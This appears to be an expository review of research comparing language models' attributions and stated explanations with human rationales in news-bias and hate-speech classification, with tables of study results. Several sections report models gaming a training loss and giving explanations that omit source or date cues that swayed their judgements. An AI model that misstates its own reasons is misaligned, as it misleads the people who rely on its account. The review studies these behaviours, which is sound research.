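| Isolated circuit | Masked | Restored from the original |
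| Circuit removed | Original | Replaced with those from the masked version |

Two scores compare these gaps:

retention = gap with isolated circuit / |gap of full model|

rescue = gap with isolated circuit − gap with circuit removed

For standard BERT base, the full gap was 0.306. A circuit of 30 heads produced a gap of 0.173 in isolation, and removing it left a gap of 0.083. Retention was therefore 0.173 / 0.306 = 0.57, and rescue was 0.173 − 0.083 = 0.09. These are the results for all eight models with 30 heads:

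| Model and training | Best AUROC | Full gap | Retention | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, standard | 0.583 | 0.306 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| BERT base, supervised | 0.566 | 0.120 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| BERT large, standard | 0.621 | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| BERT large, supervised | 0.535 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa base, standard | 0.687 | 0.126 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa base, supervised | 0.674 | 0.087 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
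| RoBERTa large, standard | 0.620 | 0.047 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa large, supervised | 0.661 | 0.071 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between retention and how closely the words a model relies on match the words people highlight. The correlation across these eight models is about −0.3. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 in either direction would be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate link.

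The retention scores are also hard to compare. Standard BERT large has the highest, but its circuit recovered 92% of a full gap of only 0.016. Chen and colleagues measured these gaps with a simple classifier trained on each model's final representations, instead of using the model's own output layer. Gaps this small are surprising for models with a macro F1 above 0.80, and suggest that the classifier captured only part of what the models use. Also, 30 heads are about a fifth of the heads in the base models but only a thirteenth of those in the large ones.

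Retention measures how concentrated a computation is. If a model responded only to the words people highlight but spread that response over hundreds of heads, a small circuit would recover little of it. Low retention therefore isn't evidence against shared cues. It also doesn't show that the attributions are unfaithful, because retention is calculated without them. A more useful measure of shared cues would be how far masking the highlighted words lowers the model's probability of "biased".

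### Comparing two bias classifiers with SHAP

In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) used SHAP to compare two classifiers trained on BABE: bias-detector and a RoBERTa model with extra training on language from the same domain.

| | bias-detector | Domain-adapted RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.852 | 0.823 |
| Precision | 0.924 | 0.970 |
| Recall | 0.801 | 0.705 |
| False-positive rate, as reported | 15.6% | 5.7% |
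| Average attribution size on false positives | 0.0354 | 0.0215 |
| Average confidence on false positives | 0.796 | 0.673 |

Ghosh applied SHAP to up to 100 true positives, 100 true negatives and 100 false positives from each model. The reported false-positive rates are the false positives' share of those samples (37 of 237 for bias-detector and 12 of 212 for the domain-adapted model), not the share of unbiased sentences wrongly flagged. The accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 1,000 sentences, 441 of them unbiased. On that basis, bias-detector wrongly flagged 8.4% of the unbiased sentences and the domain-adapted model 2.7%.

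The domain-adapted model still made far fewer false positives, but it missed 165 biased sentences, compared with 111 for bias-detector. It flagged fewer sentences overall, which may explain much of the difference in false positives. Ghosh cites a significance test (p = 0.017) to support that difference, but the test compares all errors, and bias-detector made fewer of those (148 against 177).

The words that most influenced both models were mainly evaluative or emotional, such as "dubious", which is the kind of word BABE's annotators were looking for. But in bias-detector, words had larger attributions on average in false positives than in true positives, while the domain-adapted model showed the reverse. Ghosh concludes that the domain-adapted model's attributions are better aligned with its predictions.

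### What the size of an attribution shows

Attribution size is very weak evidence of whether a model has human-like reasons. Suppose a second model scores the headline about the mayor with two of the contributions swapped, so that the loaded word "admits" adds 0.40 and the newspaper's name, "Ledger", adds 0.15. Both models have an average attribution size of 0.10 per word and give the headline a probability of 0.90. But deleting the words people highlighted lowers the probability by 0.45 in the second model and by only 0.20 in the first.

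More confident predictions tend to have larger SHAP scores, because the scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline. Bias-detector was more confident in its false positives than the domain-adapted model was, which would make its scores larger whatever words it used.

The average size of the attributions, ignoring sign, also depends on how much they cancel out. If one word in a ten-word sentence adds 0.50 and the rest add nothing, the average size is 0.05. If some words add 0.70 in total and others subtract 0.20, the output is the same but the average size is 0.09. Bias-detector's false positives contained influential words that lowered the probability of bias, such as "said" and "could", so cancellation may account for some of the larger attributions in those sentences.

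Large attributions on false positives can therefore be a sign that a model is confidently wrong. To learn about its reasons, we have to look at which words have the high scores. "Illegal" had an average attribution of 0.349 in bias-detector's true positives and 0.140 in its false positives, so the word's effect varied with its context. We can't tell from the SHAP scores whether its effect on people varies in the same way.

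### Does attention explain a model's output?

Many studies of highlights use attention weights, but researchers have disputed whether these weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention is to serve as an explanation, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs.

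Neither condition held consistently in the recurrent networks they tested. On the text classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 in simpler networks that process each word separately. They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the output unchanged. In one negative film review, the original attention was mostly on "waste". Moving it to "was" gave practically the same output, so highlighting "waste" as the reason for the label would be misleading.

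Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search gave Jain and Wallace too much freedom because it altered the weights for each text separately, while a real model computes them with components trained alongside its other parts. Finding alternative weights also doesn't show that the original ones explain nothing, because attention could be one valid explanation among several.

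Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models' performance depended on attention. On one news dataset, forcing the model to attend equally to every word lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights could hardly have affected the output. They then trained whole models to produce unusual attention weights and used those weights to guide a simple classifier that processes words separately. On short film reviews, the classifier had an F1 of 0.824 with the original weights and 0.592 with the unusual ones. Results were similar on two of the other three datasets, but on the third, a medical task, the unusual weights worked just as well.

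"Attention is not Explanation", by Jain and Wallace, found that attention agrees only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that result convincing, but their reply rebuts the strongest reading of the title, since learned attention often contains useful information about words. For comparing a model's cues with people's, the weak agreement matters more, because it makes attention alone poor evidence of which words a label depended on.

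Both studies used recurrent networks, which are now dated. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examines the same question in models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It shifts 16% to 24% of the attention and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This is a stronger test than a correlation because it changes the attention itself.

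### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Replacing attention with SHAP or a deletion test can still give conflicting results. If a model gives a 0.90 probability of bias when a sentence has loaded wording, the Ledger's name, or both, and 0.10 when it has neither, then deleting one cue from a sentence with both changes nothing, as with controlled edits. SHAP still gives each cue a score of 0.40. An explanation that cites only the loaded wording gets a sufficiency score of zero, which is perfect, because the wording alone is enough for the label. Its comprehensiveness score is also zero, which is bad, because the Ledger's name is enough for the label once the wording is removed.

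Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Either can also disagree with a third measure, infidelity, which compares the output change predicted by the attributions with the actual change. They argue that the right measure depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needed the loaded wording, while sufficiency tests whether that wording would have been enough. A study of shared cues should report both, since a model with a second, hidden cue can pass the sufficiency test.

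The two measures often agree in practice. In Muscato and colleagues' hate speech models, explanations that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. They report a strong negative correlation between the two scores and describe it as a trade-off, but lower sufficiency scores are better.

### Deleting words creates unnatural text

A model learns from whole sentences, and deletion tests give it fragments. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the strangeness of what is left. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results show how to allow for some of it. They masked words in the inference task and counted how often a trained model, Mistral 7B, changed its label:

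| Masked words | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random words | 27% |
| Words with the most attention | 44% |
| Words that people highlighted | 50% |
| All words | 69% |

Masking random words shows how much disruption masking causes by itself. Masking the highlighted words changed far more labels, which is good evidence that the model depended on them.

A second check is to mask every word. Before training, masking every word changed none of Mistral's labels, because the model gave nearly every text the same label regardless of content. No explanation could have passed a deletion test on that model. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of human rights cases, uses a fully masked text as the baseline for its sufficiency scores.

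Sufficiency can also be negative, meaning that the model is more confident when given only the selected words. In an example from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), a model rates the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" as more positive than the full sentence it comes from. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) attributes negative scores to the model being less distracted by context. In bias detection, however, people may take that context into account. If a model rates an insult as more hateful when the words "he was suspended for saying" are removed, it was right to use those words in judging the full sentence.

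Controlled edits avoid some of these problems because they leave a natural sentence, but they take more work than masking, and someone has to decide which replacement is neutral.

### Cues that highlights miss

Human highlights work best for loaded wording, where the cue is a word or phrase, though annotators often highlight different words. When an article is biased because it leaves out the other side's reply, there is nothing to highlight. Framing can depend on the order of the facts, and a quotation can change how a reader should interpret the words inside it. An annotator may consider all of this but highlight only a single loaded word, such as "admits".

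Attributions are similarly limited because they can score only the words in the text, and a single score per word doesn't show how words interact. A model that ignores quotation marks could still closely match people's highlights on sentences written in the outlet's own voice.

The comparison also leaves out texts without highlights, such as the posts that HateXplain's annotators considered normal. A model could rely on slurs in the hateful posts, as people do, but also flag harmless posts because they contain the word "Muslim". It would still match the highlights very well, and only its false positives or a test that swaps the identity term would reveal that it also relies on that word.

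## Training a model on human rationales

Researchers can train the same model with and without human rationales to see what happens to accuracy when its attributions move closer to people's highlights. Comparing existing models can't show this because they differ in many other ways. If the attributions match the highlights much better after training with rationales but accuracy barely changes, accuracy is a poor measure of that match. To conclude that accuracy is also a poor measure of reasoning alignment, we need evidence that the training changed the cues the model uses to choose labels, not just its attributions.

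### The joint loss

A classifier normally learns by minimising a label loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. Rationale training adds a second term:

total loss = label loss + α × rationale loss

The rationale loss measures how much the model's attention, or another attribution, differs from the words people highlighted. The weight α sets how much extra label loss to accept for a closer match, and at α = 0 the highlights have no effect.

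Supervised Rational Attention, a method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, uses the mean squared error:

rationale loss = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (a<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>)²

Here n is the number of words, a<sub>i</sub> is the share of attention on word i, and r<sub>i</sub> is 1 if people highlighted the word and 0 if they didn't. Suppose people highlighted "finally" and "admits" in the headline "Mayor finally admits delay, Ledger reports". If the model puts 0.6 of its attention on "Ledger", 0.3 on "admits" and 0.1 on "finally", the rationale loss is (0.6² + 0.7² + 0.9²) / 6 = 0.28. Splitting the attention evenly between the two highlighted words gives 0.08, the lowest possible value. With α = 10, that shift would cut the total loss by about 1.9. The label loss is only about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability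 of 0.90, so the rationale loss can affect training far more than the label loss does.

### A closer match at the same accuracy

The researchers trained BERT on HateXplain and a Portuguese version of BERT on HateBRXplain. They applied the rationale loss only to offensive or hateful posts with highlights, and to one of each model's 144 attention heads. They varied α from 0 to 100. "Overlap" in this table is the strict score, which requires an overlap above half.

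| α | HateXplain: macro F1 | HateXplain: overlap | HateBRXplain: macro F1 | HateBRXplain: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.019 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.397 | 0.916 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.503 | 0.916 | 0.611 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.537 | 0.906 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.572 | 0.905 | 0.751 |

Macro F1 stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 in English and between 0.902 and 0.923 in Portuguese across all 11 weights tested. Label agreement is very weak evidence about whether this head attends to the words people highlighted.

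The low starting point exaggerates the change, though. The 0.019 overlap comes from a single attention head that nobody had trained to pick out important words. The ordinary BERT model's attention scored 0.130 in the original HateXplain study. Measured from that fairer baseline, the overlap roughly quadrupled.

The overlap also rose easily. The smallest weight produced most of the gain, and supervising any other head in the same layer worked about as well (0.528 to 0.551). The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust. We would also expect this result if a head can learn to attend to the highlighted words without much effect on the rest of the model.

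Their deletion test somewhat supports that second reading. At α = 10, comprehensiveness was 0.417, compared with 0.447 for the ordinary BERT model's attention. The attended words now matched people's highlights much better, but deleting them lowered the model's confidence no more than before. The comparison is rough because 0.447 comes from the earlier study's model, not from the same head at α = 0.

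In one counterexample, a post labelled as hate speech compared admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. With rationale training, the model's attention moved to the words of the comparison, and the probability it gave "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%. The model still labelled the post offensive rather than hate speech, and a single post can't show whether the change in attention caused the rise in probability.

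### When a closer match costs accuracy

Training a model on human rationales sometimes lowers its accuracy. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) left attributions out of the loss so that the model could not learn to adjust its explanations. They instead added a term that rewards a classifier for scoring the correct label higher when it gets only the highlighted words than when it gets random words from the same text. They varied the weight of this term to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't improve on either performance or plausibility without getting worse on the other.

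Resck and colleagues used HateXplain without its "offensive" class and measured how well LIME's scores matched human rationales, meaning how well they ranked the words people had highlighted above the rest. For DistilBERT, the match rose by 1.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 84.8%. For a simpler model based on word frequencies, the match rose by 7.0 points and accuracy fell by 9.4. On film reviews and tweets, accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points either way, but the match rose by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. They chose by eye, from the test results, which models to report, so these trade-offs probably look a little better than they would on fresh data.

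In the DistilBERT model, LIME's top words became more sufficient for the label but slightly less comprehensive, meaning that those words alone supported the label better but the model didn't depend on them more. The changes may have been small partly because the researchers trained only the final layer of their language models, which left the features beneath it unchanged.

Too much weight on the highlights can even worsen a model's match with them. On BABE, where attention supervision had mixed effects, Chen and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.5 to 5 worsened BERT's match and lowered its macro F1 on validation data from 0.824 to 0.764. Weights aren't comparable between loss functions, so a weight of 5 in their experiment may have a stronger effect than a weight of 100 in Supervised Rational Attention.

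More recent work reports small gains in accuracy. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) used HateXplain and BullySent, a set of about 6,500 posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. They supervised four kinds of attribution in turn. Supervising attention raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.84 on HateXplain and from 0.83 to 0.85 on BullySent.

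All four supervised models had an F1 of 0.84 or 0.85 on BullySent, but the overlap between their top-scoring words and the highlights ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. This may not be further evidence that accuracy and overlap are separate, because the researchers scored each model with the attribution method they had used to train it, and the methods themselves could account for the range. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that training on rationales improved plausibility and faithfulness, but they report neither for the model trained without rationales, so their results can't show an improvement.

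### Changing the explanation without changing the reasons

A model can achieve a low rationale loss and still base its label on something other than the human rationale. Each layer mixes information between words, so a model could attend to "admits", as the rationale loss encourages, and pick up information about "Ledger" that earlier layers had moved there.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested for this with a relative of RoBERTa that judged whether film review snippets were positive or negative. They supervised one attribution method and then checked the model with others, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all the layers. The table gives the AUROC of two methods against human highlights (multiplied by 100, so chance is 50) and macro F1 on two test sets.

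| Training | Last-layer attention | DecompX | F1: same dataset | F1: longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention supervised | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Rollout supervised, close match required | 63.2 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Supervising the last layer's attention more than doubled the attention's score but did not change DecompX's score. Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer separately and found that only the last one had changed. They describe this as the model "hacking" the loss.

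To force a real change, they supervised attention rollout, which combines attention from all the layers, and required the rationale loss to stay near its minimum (last row). Every attribution method they checked then matched people's highlights better, but F1 fell by 3.3 points on the same dataset and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four others.

If Supervised Rational Attention changed only one head's attention, then the model's scores stayed stable because it kept the same reasons, and the experiment doesn't test whether a change of reasons would affect accuracy. The forced model is a better test, and its accuracy did change, though only slightly. F1 alone would not show that this model, at 91.1, relied more on the words people highlighted than one scoring 94.4. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and DecompX is itself an attribution method, so a deletion test on the human highlights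 would have made the case stronger.

Few studies of hate speech have made such checks. Supervised Rational Attention reports deletion tests, as do Resck and colleagues, and neither study found that the model had come to depend more on the selected words. Resck and colleagues also tested on new data and report some improvement there. Qureshi and colleagues ran deletion tests only on the supervised models. None of these studies reports controlled edits. A fairly easy test would be to train a model with and without rationales, then delete the highlighted words or swap the identity terms in the same posts and compare how often each model's label changes.

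### Robustness and fairness

The best argument for rationale training is that it sometimes improves a model's behavior, regardless of its effect on the explanations. One fairness measure, subgroup AUC, is the chance that a model scores a random toxic post that mentions a group above a random normal post that mentions the same group, combined across groups. A model that reacts mainly to the group's name will have a low subgroup AUC. In the original HateXplain study, training BERT on the highlights raised subgroup AUC from 0.762 to 0.807. A later model, which first learned to predict hidden parts of the highlights, reached 0.815.

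These gains are large enough to matter, but they don't seem to come from a closer match with people. In the HateXplain study, rationale training made BERT fairer but lowered the token F1 of its attention against the human highlights from 0.497 to 0.411, and that of its LIME scores from 0.468 to 0.452.

Supervised Rational Attention had the opposite result. The match rose sharply, but subgroup AUC on HateXplain was 0.717 at α = 0 and 0.716 at α = 100. On the Portuguese data it seems to have fallen, from about 0.90 to about 0.85. The researchers report an improvement on a related measure, which compares toxic posts that mention a group with normal posts that don't. Their model scored 0.835, against 0.757 for ordinary BERT, and they credit the rationale training. But their model scored 0.817 at α = 0, so most of the difference must come from something else in their set-up.

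A model's explanations can also match people's better for some groups than for others. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured this gap on HateXplain posts about eight groups, as the difference in match between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. They trained RoBERTa to predict which words people had highlighted, and separately trained it so that a second network could not guess the targeted group from RoBERTa's internal representation.

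| Training | Macro F1 | Match with highlights | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With highlights | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With group information suppressed | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| Both | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The highlights improved the match but barely narrowed the gap, and suppressing group information accounted for most of the narrowing. Talukdar and colleagues measured the match with integrated gradients, an attribution method they had not supervised, and SHAP gave a similar pattern. The training therefore did more than teach the model to mark the right words in the signal they supervised. However, the gain in match is small, at 0.03, and they ran no deletion tests and warn against treating a better match as faithfulness. The accuracy gains are also uncertain, because their paper gives plain RoBERTa a macro F1 of 0.691 in one comparison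 and 0.724 in another, a difference about four times the gain from adding highlights.

Results on new data are mixed too. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested attention supervision with four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets. On average it helped each model on only six to eight of the 14. The best case was BERT's detection of arguments in text, where F1 rose by 14% on topics absent from the training data and by 1% on familiar ones. We would expect this pattern if the highlights had steered BERT away from topic-specific vocabulary. But two of the other models gained nothing on the same task.

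Better results on new data don't prove that a model's reasons improved. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, supervising attention raised F1 on the longer film reviews by 2.1 points, while DecompX results stayed the same. The gain is about 1.6 standard errors, and much of it came from fewer training runs going badly, so the extra loss may have just made training more stable. Supervising attention with randomly chosen words would be a useful control, because any remaining gain could not be due to human reasons.

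Training a model on highlights also doesn't teach it to ignore the surrounding context. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 to find threats that annotators had marked in posts. Its F1 was 73.8 on new posts from the same dataset and 56.6 on synthetic posts that put familiar threats in new contexts. It recognised "should be shot" in a post attacking lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. Some of the drop may be because the synthetic posts were less natural.

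To fix this, they generated posts in which each hostile phrase appears equally often with every target, and replaced three quarters of the real training posts with them. On a test set of new combinations, Gemma's F1 for identifying the marked phrases and their roles rose from 23.0 to 45.0. Its F1 for the labels rose much less, from 46.9 to 50.3.

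## Asking the model for its reasons

Researchers can also ask a language model why it chose a label. They don't need access to the model's internals or a list of cues, and the answer can include things that word scores can't express, such as a missing reply from the other side. But the model generates the explanation as text, and it may have chosen the label for some other reason.

### Three ways to ask

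The simplest prompt asks for a label and a short free-text explanation. The model can then give any reason, which makes explanations hard to compare. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models handle reclaimed slurs, scores explanations for similarity in wording and meaning. The explanations were similar across models even where the labels differed, so a high similarity score doesn't show that two judges share a reason. For example, "the author seems to belong to the group" and "the author doesn't seem to belong to the group" are almost the same sentence but support opposite labels.

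Researchers can have annotators and models choose reasons from the same list, then count how often each reason occurs. But the list limits the possible answers, and a model may interpret a listed reason differently than the annotators do.

Researchers can also ask the model to list the words in the text that support its label. They can then compare these words with the words that people highlighted, as they do with attributions.

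The way a prompt asks for an explanation can change the label. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 60 news snippets as left, centre or right. Eight snippets got a different label when the prompt asked for a three-point explanation instead of a one-sentence one. The three-point prompt also suggested what to look for, such as policy stances, so the length of the explanation may not have caused the change. Either way, an explanation is evidence only about the label that came with it, not about one collected with a different prompt.

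As with attributions, researchers need one test for the match with people and another for faithfulness.

### Do the reasons match people's?

The most detailed comparison concerns moral judgements, not bias. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short scenarios from an existing dataset, 100 from each of five areas of ethics. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each scenario, as did seven language models. In three of the areas, the annotators and models also chose reasons from fixed lists.

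Anyone who judged an everyday action wrong selected one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises or showing respect. Each duty case had a request and an excuse. Judges decided whether the excuse was reasonable, then classified it as making the duty impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. For the justice cases, they mainly decided whether someone deserved the treatment they expected.

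The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the scenarios. The annotators agreed with one another on 88.1%.

The reasons differed more, especially in the duty cases. People most often called an excuse "irrelevant" (37.9% of their choices), while the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one case, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model called it morally wrong.

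Since "irrelevant" was people's most common choice, they can't have chosen "morally wrong" more than 37.9% of the time. The frontier models therefore chose it at least 19 percentage points more often. The models disagreed with the majority label on only about 10% of the duty cases, which is probably too few to explain the difference. But they may have used "morally wrong" as a general term for a bad excuse. Several also chose it for someone who wouldn't walk the dog because they had walked it the day before, which is hardly a serious moral wrong.

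In the everyday cases, people and models both cited harm most often. The frontier models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), while people cited honesty and promises more often. In the justice cases, people chose "deserved" more often than "not deserved" (52.0% against 37.3%), while the frontier models were almost evenly split (44.0% against 46.0%).

Machidon and colleagues also measured how often two judges gave the same reasons. For the principles, where judges could select several, the table shows the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. The other two rows show how often both judges chose the same category.

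| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday actions | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty cases | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Type of excuse, duty cases | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

People overlapped with models at 0.350 and 0.235, and with one another at only 0.420 and 0.265. In all four rows, the overlap between a person and a model is 83% to 89% of the overlap between two people. These figures include four weaker open models, so they don't show how close the frontier models came.

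The remaining gap may still matter, because a consistent model can match people better than they match one another. Suppose people randomly call 60% of excuses irrelevant and 40% morally wrong. Two people would give the same answer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model would match a person 60% of the time if it always answered "irrelevant", but only 40% if it always answered "morally wrong". The frontier models were more consistent with one another than people were, so if their most common reasons had been the same as people's, we might expect their overlap with people to exceed the overlap between people.

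Two models can also agree with people about equally often but give different reasons. Claude matched the majority label on 88.9% of the scenarios and Gemini on 88.7%. To compare their reasons, Machidon and colleagues measured the difference between each category's share of a model's choices and its share of people's choices, then averaged the differences. Claude's reasons were close to people's on this measure, while Gemini's were substantially further away. Yet in the three areas with lists of reasons, Gemini agreed with people's labels slightly more often than Claude did, averaging 90.3% to Claude's 89.0%, even though its reasons were less like people's.

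The study has only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and the researchers chose scenarios that seemed to depend on moral considerations. Its method would still suit bias labels, because annotators and a model could both choose their reasons from a list that includes loaded wording, slanted detail, missing context and an unfair generalisation about a group.

*BAIT* (2026), which is closer to news bias, tests whether models can find passages in news articles that might trigger any of nine cognitive biases in readers. For authority bias (trusting a claim because of who makes it), negativity bias and declinism (believing that things are getting worse), only 9.2% of the passages that models marked matched one that annotators had marked for the same bias. For the other six biases, 26.9% did.

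Of the passages that the models marked for authority bias but no annotator had marked for anything, 59% contained a term for an authority, compared with 26% of random text. All six models marked a sentence that only attributed a factual claim to a public health agency. The models seem to have relied on the mention of an authority, while annotators also considered how the article used it.

For simpler tasks, the words that models list match human highlights fairly well. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four small language models to classify film reviews and then list the words that supported each correct answer. In English, Cohen's kappa between these words and human highlights was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. As with attributions, though, similar accuracy didn't mean a similar match with human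 highlights. One model, Mistral-7B, classified the reviews about as well in Italian (a macro F1 of 0.97) as in English (0.98), but its kappa in Italian was only 0.31.

### When a reason leaves out a cue

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's account of its own reasons is questionable evidence because the model generates it by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. The account may still be correct, but researchers have to check it.

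One way to check a model's reasons is to add a cue that affects its judgment and see whether its explanation mentions the cue. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with a made-up label for its source (an expert, a human, a language model or unknown) or its date (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

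The table shows how often the models chose the first text.

| Judge and task | First text labelled 2025, second 1950 | First text labelled 1950, second 2025 | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini, answers | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

Source labels also affected the models' choices. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" shifted GPT-4o's choices between answers by 18 points, and swapping "human" and "language model" shifted Gemini's choices between stories by 22. Many of the other shifts were 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with only 100 pairs.

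The models made 3,400 judgements across 34 conditions, and none of their explanations mentioned the labels. The explanations instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

We shouldn't expect an acknowledgement rate of 100%, because in many pairs the label made no difference to the choice. But GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times under one labelling and 42 times under the other, so its choice must have changed in at least 30 pairs. Its explanations for those pairs left out something that affected the choice. The prompt may have encouraged these omissions by telling the models to consider correctness and clarity and to keep the explanation brief. Both models are now old, so the rate may not hold for current ones.

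These cues resemble the outlet's name in a news story, which a model could likewise rely on while citing only the loaded wording.

A cue can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested for this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with pairs of summaries, one written by a language model and the other by older software. The judges saw the summaries with true source labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge or no labels. Where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, the researchers measured how far the explanation had moved towards the new labels, and they report substantial shifts. The judges were less sensitive to the labels when they had to write down evidence from the texts before scoring them and could not revise it afterwards.

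Wang and Song found a related pattern in hate speech, where models' stated reasons for the same sentence changed with the group it named.

### When a reason cites a cue the answer didn't need

Models can also cite things that made no difference to their answers. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, studied this with six language models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named clinical concepts, usually five, as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again.

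faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

In one case about a newborn, removing three of the five cited concepts changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, so the faithfulness score was 3/5 = 0.60. The average score was 0.233 across all questions and models. It was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, so the reasons for correct answers seemed less faithful.

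Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify those answers afterwards. That is possible, but there are two simpler explanations. The first is that several findings may point to the same diagnosis, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used them all. Similarly, removing one of two sufficient cues can leave a bias label unchanged.

Second, a model that is unsure may change its answer after almost any edit, and models are probably less sure when they are wrong. Faithfulness scores were higher on questions where a model's answer varied between runs (a rank correlation of −0.466 between consistency and faithfulness). On the questions where one model, MedGemma, was least consistent, removing a cited concept changed the answer 90% of the time. The study didn't remove irrelevant details for comparison, so we can't tell how much of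 the score comes from instability.

It's also unclear what the researchers removed in the worked example. Two of the three concepts that counted as affecting the answer were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. These are conclusions a doctor would draw from the case, and the published summary of the question doesn't mention the syndrome.

The study also found that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues treat this as a sign that models agree for different reasons. However, two runs of the same model shared only about 7% on average. Most of the difference between models may therefore come from how they happened to name the concepts on a given run. Anyone comparing a model's stated reasons with people's should first check how much the model's reasons vary across identical runs.

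Other evidence is more favourable to stated reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models predicted how another model would behave, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

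These results are compatible with *The Silent Judge*, because explanations can be informative on average and still omit the shortcut a researcher is looking for. For example, if a model usually responds to loaded wording, an explanation that cites loaded wording helps to predict the model's labels, even if the explanation never mentions that the outlet's name also affects them.

### Scoring explanations of hate speech

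Some researchers have tried to turn the quality of an explanation into a score. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, average four components, each between 0 and 1:

score = (conclusion + quotation + target + consistency) / 4

| Component | What it measures for a post the model labels hateful |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Whether the explanation states a verdict |
| Quotation | How much masking the quoted words changes the model's probability of "hateful" |
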